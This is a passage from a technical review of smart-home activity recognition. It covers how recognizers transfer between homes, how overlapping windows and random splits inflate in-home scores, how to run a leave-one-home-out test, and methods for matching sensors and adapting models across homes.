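All three recognizers now score higher in Milan when trained there than when trained in Aruba, although all the scores are too low to be useful. Recognizers trained in Kyoto7 appear to do slightly better in Milan than those trained locally, but they had fewer labels to choose from, so that comparison is less reliable.

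Only the recognizers trained and tested in Aruba detect named activities reasonably well. In Milan and Kyoto7, accuracy is low even when recognizers are tested in the home they were trained in, so it would be misleading to describe the other results as accuracy lost by moving to a new home.

The "Other" label also explains much of the variation in the accuracy table. In each of the six pairs, the recognizer with the highest accuracy also had the highest F1 for "Other". For example, when trained on Kyoto7 and tested in Milan, E-FCN had an accuracy of 39.9% and TDOST 6.5%. Their F1 scores for "Other" were 59 and 7, but on the five named activities E-FCN averaged only about 5 points more than TDOST.

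### The complications of Kyoto7

TDOST trained in Aruba is an even clearer case of a recognizer that predicts little except "Other". In Kyoto7, its F1 was 54 for that label and no more than 0.2 for any named activity. Its accuracy was still 73.8% when measured by window because, as *TRACE* explains, it mostly predicted "Other", a label that covers many sensor events in Kyoto7. Measured by time, its accuracy was 37.5%. The window score alone might suggest that this recognizer transferred better than any other in the study.

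Kyoto7 is also a poor test of moving to a new home because two people lived there. *TRACE* describes it as a single-resident home, but the original annotations have separate labels for each resident's sleep and work, which *TRACE* merges into "Sleep" and "Work". If one resident sleeps while the other works, a recognizer that gives one label at a time can't report both activities. This problem affects both local and imported recognizers, and could help explain why even local training gave such low scores.

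Tests involving Kyoto7 also use only six labels, leaving out eating and leaving home, while tests between Aruba and Milan use eight. The gap of 59 to 80 points between Kyoto7's recognizers and local ones in Aruba therefore only approximates the loss. The comparison between Milan and Aruba is cleaner, although the Milan resident's pet could also set off the motion sensors.

### How few homes support the estimate

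The six pairs of homes come from only three homes. Each home appears in four pairs, so an unusual one like Milan affects most of the results. Accuracy also varied considerably across repeated tests of the same pair. The standard deviation was 13 to 14 points for the recognizers trained in Aruba and tested in Milan, and 18 points for E-FCN trained in Kyoto7 and tested in Milan.

E-FCN's scores come from only three homes, too few to estimate the average loss precisely. Compared with local training, the two recognizers trained elsewhere were on average 57 points less accurate in Aruba, 3 points less accurate in Kyoto7 and 26 points more accurate in Milan. The mean across the three homes is a loss of 11 points. If we treat the homes as a random sample and ignore the differences in their label lists, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from a gain of 93 points to a loss of 115. That covers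 almost every possible result, since accuracy can't fall by more than 100 points.

More days of recording in Aruba, Milan and Kyoto7 would hardly narrow this range, because most of the uncertainty comes from differences between homes. If other homes varied as much as these three, it would take nearly 70 homes to estimate the average loss to within 10 points. That number is rough because it is based on the spread among three homes.

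The baselines add some uncertainty, because researchers who present a new system have less reason to tune its competitors carefully. The in-home scores in Milan are very low, and better training might have raised them. For comparison, the plain LSTM that Srivatsa P and Plötz trained there had an F1 of 30.6, though they scored it differently. The researchers were at least familiar with TDOST, since Thomas Plötz worked on both it and the new system.

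Each recognizer in these tests also learned from only one home. In a leave-one-home-out test, it would train on every available home except the target. This might give better results because the training data would cover more than one household's way of living, but with three homes, the recognizer could train on only two.

Fiori and colleagues use a somewhat wider selection of homes: Aruba, Milan, all the van Kasteren homes except one they consider too simple, and two collections from Orange Labs. They leave out the other CASAS homes so that their model doesn't become too specialized in CASAS data. When they test on a dataset, they keep all of it out of pretraining, the stage in which the model learns general patterns from other logs. But they then fine-tune the model on that dataset, so the results measure how well it adapts with some data from the target home, which is easier than working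 there from the first day.

Sensor logs are plentiful, with 189 homes in the CASAS collection alone. But to run a leave-one-home-out test on them, researchers would need reliable labels in each home and a common definition of the activities.

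## Why tests inside one home gave scores that were too high

Most published scores for activity recognizers come from tests inside one home. Researchers train the recognizer on one part of the home's log and report its score on another. Several routine choices in such a test can raise the score by tens of points without improving the recognizer.

These choices also distort the comparison between homes. Suppose a recognizer scores 95 in its own home and 40 in another, so the move seems to lower its score by 55 points. If a stricter test at home would have given 57, the move accounts for only 17 of those points, and the way the researchers tested at home accounts for the other 38.

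### Overlapping windows in a random split

If a window holds L events and the next one starts s events later, the two share this fraction of their events:

overlap = (L − s) / L

Consecutive windows share two thirds of their events (20 of 30) when each window has 30 events and the step is 10, and 95% (19 of 20) when each window has 20 events and the step is 1.

Overlap does no harm in a live system, but it inflates test scores when researchers shuffle the windows and use, say, 80% for training and 20% for testing. Both neighbours of a test window are then also in the test set only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time, so 96% of test windows have at least one immediate neighbour in the training data. If each window holds 20 events and the windows advance one event at a time, that neighbour shares 19 of its 20 events with the test window.

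Neighbouring windows usually have the same label too. The median activity in Milan has 55 events, according to Liu and colleagues. At a step of 1, an activity of that length produces 55 windows, and only the first follows a window with a different label. A program that copied the preceding window's label would label the other 54 correctly without learning anything about the activity.

Tello, Degeler and Lazovik (2023), in *Too Good To Be True*, measured the effect on the Milan dataset. They used windows of 30 events with a step of 1 and trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, on 80% of them. They first picked the 80% at random, then repeated the experiment with all windows from the same date on the same side of the split. Weighted F1 fell from 95.2 to 56.6, and balanced accuracy, the share of correct labels averaged over the activities, fell from 92.9% to 60.1%.

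The results for "Other" suggest that the first model had mostly memorized neighbouring windows. These leftover moments have little in common, yet the model got 94% of them right after the random split, compared with 32% after the split by date. Part of the overall fall may reflect real differences between days, but a recognizer in use always works on new days, so the lower score is the relevant one. Even that score may be slightly too high, because the training days could include days after the test days.

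Tello and colleagues list 18 studies from 2017 to 2023 that combine sliding windows with random splits, most of them on phone or wearable sensors. In one of these studies, Damien Bouchabou and co-workers presented a convolutional network in 2021 with F1 scores of 99% to 100% in Aruba and above 94% in Milan. In a survey from the same year, they warn that shuffled, strongly overlapping windows make the training and test sets too similar.

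*Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (Platte, Thomanek and colleagues, 2026) measured how scores rise with overlap. It used magnetic readings from smartphones in two German mines, not smart-home data, and the recognizer had to work out which stretch of tunnel the phone was in. With random splits and otherwise matched settings, raising the step between window starts from 2 samples to 20, which reduces overlap, lowered precision by a median of 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Raising it from 2 to 100 lowered precision by 0.26, though that figure comes from only 14 pairs of runs. A larger step also leaves fewer windows to train on, so the change in overlap can't account for all of the fall.

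The mine data also suggest that testing on a random split can lead researchers to choose the wrong model. Platte and colleagues trained 112 configurations under three kinds of split. Median precision was 0.99 with a random split, 0.80 on a phone absent from training, and 0.53 when both the phone and the person carrying it were new. Among the 83 configurations that scored above 0.95 on the random split, those with higher scores tended to do worse on the other two splits (rank correlations of −0.56 and −0.65). Adding the phone's tilt as an input usually helped on the random split, but it made results worse on a new phone for models that used the full magnetic reading. The effect could be smaller in homes, but a researcher who compares recognizers by random split would not detect it.

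Setting the step equal to the window length stops windows from sharing events, but two successive windows from one night's sleep still look much alike. Splitting the log by whole days mostly solves both problems. In the *TRACE* tests, which used 20-day test blocks, training and test windows could share events only at the edges of a block. Researchers also need to remove duplicates before they split the log, because a random split can put one copy in training and the other in testing. Bouchabou and colleagues found duplicated events and even duplicated days in Milan's log.

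### Windows cut at the annotations

Many tests use the pure windows described earlier, cut at the annotated start and end of each activity. This removes the hardest moments, when the resident has just begun something new and most of the recent events belong to the previous activity. It can also mean that the recognizer receives the whole activity before it outputs a label, which Bouchabou and colleagues note rules out real-time use.

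Liu and colleagues show how much easier the task becomes. In their version of this test, each activity supplies one window with its first 100 events. If the activity has only 12 events, 88 zeros fill the rest, which also gives away how short it was. They tested five existing recognizers and their own, LastAct, under three protocols:

- In the episode-based test, they assigned these windows at random to three groups, and trained on two groups and tested on the third.
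- In the day-based test, they kept the same kind of window but trained on the first 60% of days, used the next 20% to decide when to stop training, and tested on the last 20%.
- In the raw-stream test, they kept the split by days but moved a 100-event window through the test days one event at a time, ignoring the annotations. The correct answer was the latest annotated activity in the window.

The table gives macro F1. DeepCASAS and TDOST are the recognizers from the previous section. DCNN represents a window as an image, with one axis for the order of events and the other for the sensors. TCN is a convolutional network in which each successive layer covers events further back in the window. CPC is first trained on unlabelled logs to predict what comes next.

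| Recognizer | Milan, episode-based | Milan, day-based | Milan, raw stream | Aruba, episode-based | Aruba, day-based | Aruba, raw stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCASAS | 61.8 | 59.8 | 36.7 | 60.3 | 63.0 | 38.6 |
| DCNN | 67.5 | 61.1 | 35.6 | 68.4 | 65.6 | 36.4 |
| TCN | 73.2 | 65.2 | 34.4 | 76.6 | 78.0 | 37.0 |
| CPC | 73.3 | 68.9 | 32.7 | 74.3 | 83.4 | 38.4 |
| TDOST | 73.7 | 63.4 | 34.9 | 75.3 | 71.9 | 36.5 |
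| LastAct | 71.5 | 62.3 | 40.1 | 76.0 | 70.3 | 44.6 |

Testing on later days lowered the five existing recognizers' scores by 2 to 10 points in Milan. In Aruba, three of them scored higher on later days, perhaps because the last fifth of the log happened to be easier. Removing the annotated boundaries lowered all five scores much more, by another 23 to 36 points in Milan and 24 to 45 in Aruba.

Those figures probably understate the loss. For the raw-stream test, Liu and colleagues also retrained the recognizers on windows from throughout each activity, because the first 100 events don't represent a long activity well. With the original training, TDOST scored 26.4 in Milan instead of 34.9. All three tests also exclude from their scores the time that annotators left unlabelled, which a live system would have to handle.

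The ranking of the recognizers changes too. Among the five existing recognizers in Milan, DeepCASAS scores lowest on episodes but highest on the raw stream, while CPC falls from second to last. The raw-stream scores are within four points of each other, so the new ranking is uncertain, but the episode-based ranking clearly doesn't hold on the raw stream.

Boundaries between activities have such a large effect because many activities are short. When windows of L events advance one event at a time, an activity with n events is the correct label for n windows, but only n − L + 1 of them contain only its events. Milan's median activity has 55 events, so 26 of its 55 windows contain nothing else when L is 30, and none do when L is 100. In the raw stream, 56% of Milan's 100-event windows spanned more than one activity. TDOST scored 61.1 on the windows that held a single activity, close to its day-based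 score, and 7.0 on windows where the latest activity supplied at most a fifth of the events.

LastAct estimates the boundary between activities from the sensor events. It draws each event as a dot on a small floor plan, turning a window of events into a sequence of images. One part of the program predicts whether the window mixes activities. If it does, another part estimates where the latest activity began, and the classifier gives almost no weight to anything earlier. In Milan, with 100-event windows, the estimate fell within two events of the true boundary about 70% of the time. Using estimated boundaries instead of the true ones lowered macro F1 on mixed windows by 7 to 10 points.

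The benefit again depends on how the researchers built the test. Liu and colleagues also constructed mixed windows around the annotated starts of activities, with a fixed share of events from the new activity. When that share was 10% to 30%, LastAct scored 61.1 on later days in Milan, and no other recognizer scored above 8.4. In the raw stream, LastAct scored 21.3 when the latest activity supplied at most 20% of the events and 36.4 when it supplied 21% to 40%. The best scores among the other recognizers were 8.5 and 22.1. LastAct's lead was smaller in the raw stream probably in part because the constructed set leaves out some of the hardest cases, since very short activities can't supply enough events for many of its windows. On single-activity windows from Milan's raw stream, LastAct scored 51.2, lower than all five existing recognizers. Across all windows in that stream, it led by about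 3 points.

### What the score counts

Even on the raw stream, a test that counts every window equally gives little weight to long, quiet activities, as in the Aruba tests. In Milan, "Sleep" was the correct label for 6,662 of the 84,044 raw-stream windows (8%), so a recognizer could miss all of them and still be right on the other 92%.

To score by time, researchers keep each predicted label until the next one replaces it, then compare the resulting timeline with the annotations. Scoring by time doesn't always lower the result. In *TRACE*, the recognizers trained in the Aruba home scored higher there by time than by window.

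Accuracy alone, whether measured by window or by time, can also hide a failure on rare activities. Shi, Zhang and Shi (2026), in *When 10,000 Windows Are Not 10,000 Tests*, compared two classifiers on recordings from body-worn sensors, again not from smart homes. In one dataset, the difference in accuracy was small enough to be due to chance, but one classifier's macro F1 was 13 to 18 points higher.

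Leaving activities out of the average can also raise macro F1. Bouchabou and colleagues describe researchers who delete rare activities or thin out common ones, which improves the score but leaves data that no longer represent the resident's life. Activities can also drop out by accident. When Liu and colleagues tested every hundredth window of Milan's stream instead of every window, all six recognizers gained 4 to 6 points. Their average skips any activity that has no test windows. Evening medication, for example, had 113 windows in the full stream, and every recognizer scored zero on it. The smaller sample would include about one of those windows, or none. If the average covered 15 activities, dropping that zero would raise TDOST's score from 34.9 to 37.4.

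### A sound leave-one-home-out test

None of these corrections turns an in-home test into a test of a new home. For body-worn sensors, Tello and colleagues recommend holding out each person in turn. The same idea applied to homes gives the following procedure:

1. Treat all recordings from one building as one home, so that the numbered Kyoto recordings stay together.
2. Fix the list of activities and their definitions before any training, based on what the recognizer's users need. Translate every home's labels by the same rules.
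3. Set aside everything from one home, the target. Decide what an installer would really have there, such as a sensor list and a floor plan, and give the recognizer only that.
4. Choose the settings using the source homes alone. Hold out each source home in turn, train on the rest, and keep the settings with the best average score.
5. Calculate anything else that depends on data, such as the mean and spread used to rescale temperature readings, from the source homes.
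6. Train once more on all the source homes with the chosen settings, and then change nothing.
7. Run the recognizer through the target home's log in order, without annotated boundaries. Report the share of time correct, macro F1 and the F1 for each activity.
8. Repeat the whole procedure with every other home as the target. Report each home's score beside the average, along with the score of a program that always gives the most common label from the source homes.

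With six homes and ten candidate settings, the fourth step alone takes 6 × 5 × 10 = 300 training runs. Training ten recognizers for each target and reporting the one that scores best there takes fewer runs, but it leaks information from the target home. If 20 settings are equally good and their scores in the target home vary independently by chance with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best score will on average be 9 points too high. Using the target home's score to decide when to stop training causes the same leak.

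Window length, which *TRACE* adjusted for the studio apartment, is a less obvious case. Adjusting it is legitimate if an installer would have a few days of unlabelled logs before choosing it. If the system has to work from the first day, the choice uses information that nobody would have yet.

Merging labels can also leak information about the target home into the test. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, three recognizers mistook 65% to 87% of dishwashing windows for meal preparation. If researchers saw this in a target home and then merged the two activities into "kitchen work", those errors would disappear from the score. Merging them beforehand is fine if the recognizer's users don't care about the difference. Removing activities that the target home's annotator never used can also raise the score, because the recognizer can no longer give those answers wrongly. An installer wouldn't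 know which answers to rule out, so a fair test keeps them all as possible answers. It also reports separately any activity that occurs only in the target home.

### Counting homes instead of windows

A leave-one-home-out test on six homes has a sample size of six, even if it produces hundreds of thousands of labelled windows. If Milan's 84,044 raw-stream windows were independent, an accuracy of 40% would have a margin of error of about 0.3 points. But if the six homes' scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error of their average is 15/√6, or about 6 points, and the 95% t-interval extends about 16 points either way. Even that interval is approximate, since any two of the six recognizers share four of their five training homes.

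Shi and colleagues measured the effect of the same mistake with people instead of homes. Overlapping the windows by 75% gave them nearly four times as many test windows from body-worn recordings, but only 1.75 to 1.94 times as much information about which classifier was better. They also simulated comparisons between two equally accurate classifiers, in which a standard test should find a false difference about 5% of the time. When the claim was about new people, treating windows as independent produced a false difference in 72% of the simulations. Counting each person once reduced this to 5.5%. The simulations don't provide a rate for smart homes, but claims about new homes are also based on many windows from each of a few homes.

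The homes in such a test may also resemble each other more than they resemble the next customer's home. If they all come from the CASAS collection, the held-out home has a new resident and a new layout, but the same laboratory chose its sensors and where to put them. Bouchabou and colleagues note that the CASAS volunteers are mainly elderly and that few ordinary homes have the equipment found in research datasets, such as a sensor on a kitchen cabinet. Holding out all of one laboratory's homes at once would be a harder and more realistic test, but it would reduce the sample further, to the number of laboratories.

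### Where an in-home test is the right one

A test inside one home is appropriate if an installer will collect labels and train a recognizer in every home. LastAct is meant for that case. It needs some labelled data from the home where it will run, and Liu and colleagues state that their results don't establish how well it would work in other homes. The average over several homes still matters, because a buyer wants to know how often local training succeeds, but there is no need to test on a home that was left out of training.

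The split should then follow the order of events in use, with training on earlier days and testing on later ones. Bouchabou and colleagues describe two common ways to split the data by day. One tests on a single day at a time and trains on all the others, including later days that a live system wouldn't have yet. The other takes six consecutive days, trains on the first four and tests on the last two, then moves the block forward by a day and repeats. This second method keeps the order and limits the effect of slowly changing habits, so it suits a system the installer will retrain often, but it can't show how a recognizer trained once would perform months later.

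An in-home test can also measure how much labelling is enough. Researchers can train on the first 3, 7, 14 and 28 days of a log, test each version on the raw stream from the same later weeks, and plot the scores to see where extra days stop helping. The curve would show how many days of labelling to ask of a resident before the recognizer is good enough to use. A carer can't work that out from an episode-based score of 74 in Milan.

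## Matching the sensors of one home to those of another

Labeling data from every home takes a lot of time. Rashidi and Cook, in *Activity Recognition Based on Home to Home Transfer Learning*, report that an expert needed at least an hour to annotate one day of data from their test apartments, so four weeks of data would take at least 28 hours. Transfer learning can reduce this work, but it first has to make data from different sensors comparable.

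*Transfer Learning in Human Activity Recognition* (Dhekane and Plötz, 2024) reviews 205 papers on smart homes and wearable devices. It divides the smart-home methods for handling different sensors into those that match sensors in one home with sensors in the other and those that convert both homes' logs into a common set of features without matching individual sensors. Most of the experiments use the CASAS or van Kasteren homes, so the evidence comes from a narrow range of buildings and equipment.

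### Matching by hand

The simplest method needs a floor plan and a sensor list for each home. Someone pairs each target sensor with the source sensor that covers the same room or does the same job, and a program renames the target home's events to match. The source recognizer then labels the activities in the renamed log. The method needs no activity labels from the target home.

Suppose the source home is the one in the earlier made-up example of a morning, with motion sensors in the bedroom, hallway and kitchen and a contact sensor on the fridge door. The target home is a flat without a hallway, with one motion sensor in the bedroom, two in the kitchen and one in a study.

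| Target sensor | Source sensor |
|---|---|
| Bedroom motion | Bedroom motion |
| Kitchen motion, near the stove | Kitchen motion |
| Kitchen motion, near the table | Kitchen motion |
| Study motion | None |
| None | Hallway motion |
| None | Fridge door |

The two kitchen sensors can share a name, but the same amount of cooking then produces more kitchen events than in the source home. A recognizer that counts events would need to correct for this, while one that only checks whether a sensor fired is less affected.

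The missing hallway and fridge sensors cause a subtler error. Naive Bayes also multiplies in a factor for each silent sensor, equal to one minus its firing rate. In a window where only the kitchen sensor fired, treating the two missing sensors as silent makes cooking about 12 times as probable as sleeping, using the firing rates from the first naive Bayes example. Sensors that don't exist provide no evidence, and leaving both out of the product raises the ratio to 32.

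There is no good way to handle the study sensor. If the program drops its events, an hour at the desk looks like an hour with no events in the bedroom or kitchen. Sleeping then scores 0.60 × 0.10 × 0.98, or about 0.059, and cooking scores 0.05 × 0.80 × 0.05, or 0.002, so the recognizer labels the hour as sleeping. Pairing the study with the bedroom makes this worse, because the score for sleeping rises to 0.53. The source log contains no work in a study, so the installer has to write a rule for that room or collect labels there. An extra room in the source home would do less harm, because the recognizer could ignore it.

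Matching sensors by hand also takes work for each pair of homes. Ten homes form 45 pairs, but only ten descriptions are needed if each home's sensors are described in the same terms.

### Shared features and borrowed starting values

Van Kasteren, Englebienne and Kröse use such a common description in *Transferring knowledge of activity recognition across sensor networks* (2010). They group sensors by location and function, so that a stove sensor in one home and a microwave sensor in another could both become "kitchen heating". Labelled source homes then supply the starting values for a model of the target home. For a hidden Markov model, the procedure runs as follows:

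1. Replace each sensor in every home with its shared feature.
2. Count, in the source homes, how often each feature occurs during each activity and how often one activity follows another.
3. Use these tables to estimate how probable each activity is at each moment of the target home's unlabelled log.
4. Recalculate the tables from those probabilities, and repeat the last two steps until the tables stop changing.

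The last two steps are an example of expectation-maximization, or EM. If the target home has some labels, the program can keep those labels fixed while it estimates the rest. The output is a model fitted to the target home. Van Kasteren and co-workers tested their method on three large datasets and reported that it performed well in a home with little or no labelled data.

EM looks for tables that explain the sensor readings, and several different tables may explain them equally well. In the earlier home with more desk work, the resident was eating in 25% of the windows, and the table sensor fired in 65% of them. The source model starts with eating at 75%, and with firing rates of 0.8 for eating and 0.6 for work. It therefore gives eating a probability of 80% when the sensor fires and 60% when it doesn't. Averaged over the target log, this makes

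0.65 × 0.8 + 0.35 × 0.6 = 73% eating

The recalculated firing rates are 0.71 for eating and 0.48 for work. These rates reproduce the observed overall rate of 65% exactly, so further rounds of EM change nothing, and it stops with eating's share estimated at 73%, although the true share is 25%.

If the firing rates were held fixed, repeated rounds of EM would bring the share down to the correct 25%, but fixed rates would be wrong for a resident who eats on the sofa. More sensors and the order of activities reduce the number of possible tables, though the starting values can still determine which of the remaining tables EM finds.

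Programs can also learn shared features from the logs. Word2Vec, a method developed for text, gives each word a list of numbers, with similar lists for words that appear in similar contexts. Applied to a sensor log, it gives similar lists to sensors that appear near the same other sensors in the log. Separate runs in two homes would produce unrelated numbers. Dhekane and Plötz describe a remedy that fixes the numbers of sensors common to both homes and adjusts the others to fit. In the invented flat, the bedroom and kitchen sensors could be the fixed ones. The study sensor would get its own numbers, but it still wouldn't be linked to an activity.

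### Matching activities along with sensors

Rashidi and Cook's method also uses the times and durations of activities. Its inputs are a labelled log from the source home, an unlabelled log from the target home, and the room each sensor is in.

1. In the source home, merge all instances of an activity into one template that holds its usual start times, durations, rooms and sensors. Keep only the sensors that help to predict the activity.
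2. In the target home, cut the log wherever the next event comes from a different room, and group similar pieces into templates without labels.
3. Compare every source template with every target template.
4. Raise the match between two sensors if they appear in well-matched activities, then recalculate the activity matches from the sensor matches. Repeat.
5. Give each target template the label of its best match.

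The output is a labelled target log, which can then train any ordinary recognizer.

The comparison in the third step adds up four similarities, each between 0 and 1, for start time, duration, room and the sensors involved. Suppose the source resident goes to bed at 11 p.m. and sleeps for eight hours, and a target template starts at 10 p.m. in the bedroom and lasts seven. The start times differ by one hour out of 24, which gives 0.96. The durations give 1 − 1/8 = 0.88, and the rooms give 1. A one-hour nap on the living-room sofa at 2 p.m. would score 0.63, 0.13 and 0. Someone who works nights and sleeps during the day would score much lower on start time, although the room and duration might still be enough for a match.

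Rashidi and Cook tested the method on three months of data from each of three apartments, which gave six source-target pairs. They used between 1 and 14 days of unlabelled target data and at most one labelled day. Annotators had marked 11 activities in each apartment, but the method dropped those for which it found no characteristic sensor, leaving 11, 10 and 9 source templates. It dropped eating in two apartments, where the residents ate at irregular times and in different places, and taking medicine in one. Rashidi and Cook regard this as a way to avoid matching very irregular activities, but it removes the labels that a carer monitoring meals or medication needs.

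The program also merged some activities in the target apartments. With three days of unlabelled data, it found only seven or eight templates, partly because relaxing and eating happened at similar times and places. Housekeeping was so rare that a few days of data might not contain it.

The largest apartment, which had two bedrooms and a workspace, was a better source for the smaller apartments than they were for it. This fits the example of the flat, where the main difficulty was a target room with no counterpart in the source. With three days of unlabelled data and no target labels, Rashidi and Cook report that 83% of templates were matched correctly in a favourable case and 67% in a less favourable one. These percentages are not shares of time. With about seven templates, each correct match adds 14 points, so the two cases differ by roughly one activity.

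Rashidi and Cook also trained two recognizers on the transferred labels, a hidden Markov model and a nearest-neighbour method, which copies the label of the most similar activity. The two performed about equally well. But Rashidi and Cook didn't compare them with a recognizer trained only on the one labelled day from the target apartment, so we don't know how much the other apartment's data contributed.

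### Searching for the best match

A program can test possible matches if it has a few labels from the target home. In *Heterogeneous Transfer Learning for Activity Recognition using Heuristic Search Techniques*, Feuz and Cook use a recognizer trained in the source home, unchanged. Their program assigns each target feature to a source feature, runs the recognizer on the converted data and searches for the assignment that produces the fewest errors. The program doesn't need the sensors' locations.

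Trying every assignment is impossible because each of Milan's 33 sensors could be matched to any of Aruba's 39, giving 39³³, or about 3 × 10⁵², possibilities. Feuz and Cook therefore tried a greedy search and a genetic algorithm, which varies and recombines promising assignments. Their third method compares statistics about each feature, called meta-features. It can run without target labels, but they focus on the version that uses a few.

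When a search for the best sensor assignment has few labels to guide it, a useless assignment can look accurate by luck. Suppose the labelled target data consist of 20 independent windows, half eating and half work. A useless assignment that gives the right label half the time would still get at least 16 windows right in about 0.6% of cases. Among 1,000 such assignments, about six would therefore appear at least 80% accurate.

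The test used 18 apartments in one assisted-care facility, far more homes than in the other studies here. All three methods beat the comparison methods "in several situations". The comparisons included matching by hand and using no transfer at all. Combining several source apartments raised accuracy further. The apartments all belonged to one facility, so transferring to a private house with different equipment could be harder.

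### Sharing labels among homes

Ye, Dobson and Zambonelli (2020) object to matching sensors by their statistics. If one resident has breakfast at 6 a.m. and another at 9 a.m., a method that uses the time of day could pair the wrong sensors. Using the gaps between events can also mislead, because the gaps are shorter in a home with more sensors. Their method, XLearn, instead compares what each sensor is attached to and where it is, using a hand-written hierarchy of objects and places (an ontology).

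For two entries in the hierarchy, let N₃ be the number of steps from the top down to their closest shared category, and N₁ and N₂ the steps from that category down to each entry. Their similarity is

2N₃ / (N₁ + N₂ + 2N₃)

The closest category shared by "door" and "cup" is "artifact", one step from the top. The door is three steps below it and the cup four, so their similarity is 2 / (3 + 4 + 2), or 0.22. The similarity of two sensors is the average of their object and location similarities.

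This average can produce odd matches. If the door and the cup are both in a kitchen, their location similarity is 1, so the sensors' overall similarity is 0.61. With the threshold of 0.5 that Ye and colleagues use in their example, opening the kitchen door in one home would count partly as moving a cup in another.

Differences in sensor density also cause problems. XLearn describes a one-minute window by each sensor's share of the events. To convert the window to another home's sensors, it averages the shares of all similar sensors, weighted by similarity. If the flat's two kitchen sensors produce 50% and 30% of the events and are weighted equally, the source home's kitchen sensor gets a value of 40%, although 80% of the events came from the kitchen.

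XLearn doesn't treat one home as the source and another as the target. Each home contributes a few labelled windows and may lack labels for some activities. The program then works in four steps:

1. It groups similar windows within each home. If all the labels in a group agree, it spreads that label to the rest of the group.
2. It trains a naive Bayes model for each home on the enlarged set of labels.
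3. It converts windows to the other homes' sensors, runs every home's model on them and trains another classifier to combine the answers. This classifier also uses each model's estimated reliability and the distance to labelled groups.
4. It accepts the 20 most confident new labels, translates them into the activity names of the home concerned, retrains and repeats.

The output is a label for every window in every home.

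Ye and colleagues tested XLearn on three single-resident houses recorded by the University of Amsterdam, each with about 500 windows and seven activities, and on a two-resident CASAS apartment with 70,053 windows and 13 activities. With about six labelled windows from each home, it reached nearly 85% accuracy and a macro F1 above 75 out of 100, better than naive Bayes trained on each home's own labels.

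Part of that advantage comes from labels from other homes, which can cover activities that the local labels don't. Six labelled windows can cover at most six of the CASAS apartment's 13 activities, so a recognizer trained only on them can't exceed a macro F1 of 46 there, even if it makes no mistakes on those six. In the Amsterdam houses, the limit is 86.

The test was also easier than a real installation. Ye and colleagues removed all unannotated time and chose the labelled windows at random from the whole log. An installer who collected six labels on the first day might get only six minutes of the same activity, such as breakfast. The program could also use the unlabelled test windows to form its groups, which suits labelling an old log better than recognizing activities live.

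When Ye and colleagues labelled the central window of each of the two largest groups in every home, accuracy reached nearly 70% and macro F1 about 40, well above the results for two random windows. This would be a sensible way to choose which windows to ask a new resident to label, although the largest groups may all belong to one or two common activities.

Translating activity names remains difficult. "Sleep" in one Amsterdam house matched six activities in the CASAS apartment equally well. XLearn also confused breakfast, dinner and drinks, which involve similar places and objects, because it did not use the time of day.

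### Making two homes look alike

Domain adaptation covers methods that adjust a model to a new setting, often without labels from it. The adversarial version trains three parts together. A feature network turns each window into a list of numbers, an activity classifier predicts the activity from those numbers, and a home classifier guesses which home the window came from. The feature network has two aims: to help the activity classifier succeed on labelled source windows, and to make the home classifier fail on windows from both homes. Training therefore adjusts the feature network to reduce

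activity error − λ × home-classification error

where λ sets the importance of making the homes look alike. If the home classifier can do no better than chance, the features no longer identify the home. The activity classifier then runs on the target home's features.

The method needs a log from the target home, but the log can be unlabelled. It doesn't reconcile Aruba's 42 input numbers with Milan's 36, so the homes must already share an input format or have separate networks to produce one. Dhekane and Plötz discuss this kind of training mainly for wearable devices. For homes, they list a related model, the bidirectional generative adversarial network, among the ways to build a common set of features.

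*Floorplan-Context-Aware Cross-Environment Human Activity Recognition from mmWave Radar Point Clouds* (2026) tests recognizers that use radar sensors fixed in the home. Radar records a moving body as a cloud of points, so the findings may not apply to motion and door sensors, but the test design is useful. The paper compares an unadapted recognizer with two adversarial methods, fine-tuning on target labels, and its own method. One of the adversarial methods, DANN, works as described above, while the other, CDAN, also gives the home classifier the predicted activity. The first 20% of each recording is available for adaptation, and the paper tests all the methods on the same later windows.

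Each of those first portions contains all ten activities, but a short recording from an ordinary home may miss some. In one of Rashidi and Cook's apartments, the resident did the housekeeping once a month, so a week of data would probably contain none. Adversarial training on that week could make some other activity resemble housekeeping, because the source data include housekeeping and the target data don't.

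### Why different proportions cause errors

The same problem arises when both homes have the same activities in different proportions. In the earlier example, the ratio of eating to work was 3 to 1 in the source home and 1 to 3 in the target home. If a feature network separated the two activities perfectly in both homes, an activity classifier trained in the source home would make no mistakes in the target home. But with equal amounts of data from each home, the home classifier could still be right 75% of the time by guessing "source" for eating and "target" for work.

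To defeat the home classifier, the feature network has to make the two homes' features equally common. The activity classifier will then answer "eating" for the same share of windows, *s*, in both homes. Since eating makes up 75% of the source windows and 25% of the target windows, the errors must satisfy

source error ≥ |0.75 − *s*| and target error ≥ |*s* − 0.25|

The two error rates therefore add up to at least 50%. If the classifier stays perfect in the source home, *s* is 75%, and at least half of the target windows get the wrong label after adaptation, although all of them were labeled correctly before it.

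Real homes differ enough in how often each activity occurs to affect a recognizer's accuracy. Based on counts from Thukral and colleagues, eating makes up 60% of the eating and work instances in Aruba and 29% of the nearest equivalents in Milan. A classifier that was perfect in Aruba and gave the same proportion of each answer in Milan would mislabel at least 31% of these Milan instances.

Weighting can correct the proportions before training. In the invented example, each source eating window would count as a third of a window and each work window as three. Weighting requires an estimate of the target proportions, which an unlabelled log provides only if the activities produce the same readings in both homes. CDAN is designed to align each activity separately, but it must first predict the target activities. If it misclassifies desk work as eating, it will align desk work in the target home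 with eating in the source home.

Equal proportions don't guarantee a correct alignment either, because a feature network could still swap eating and work in the target home without the home classifier detecting it.

### When source data makes the result worse

Negative transfer means that a recognizer does worse with source data than without it. Suppose the table sensor fired in 80 of 100 eating windows in the source home, but the target resident eats on the sofa and the sensor fires in only 2 of 20 labelled eating windows. The target labels alone give the correct rate of 10%. Pooling both homes gives 82 / 120, or 68%. It would take 600 labelled target windows to bring the pooled estimate down to 20%.

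Pooling helps if the two residents have the same habits, because an estimate from two target windows alone would have a standard error of 28 percentage points, compared with 4 for the source home's 100 windows. Source data are most useful when the homes are similar and target labels are scarce, and most harmful when the residents' habits differ and the installer already has enough labels to learn the target resident's. Giving the source data less weight is a compromise. If the 100 source windows count as only ten, the pooled estimate is 33%, which is still too high but much closer to the target home's rate.

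To detect negative transfer, researchers have to compare the transferred recognizer with one trained on the target labels alone. A method that uses no target labels should instead at least match the unadapted source recognizer.

| Method | Homes | Labels from each target home | Reported result | Training on those labels alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
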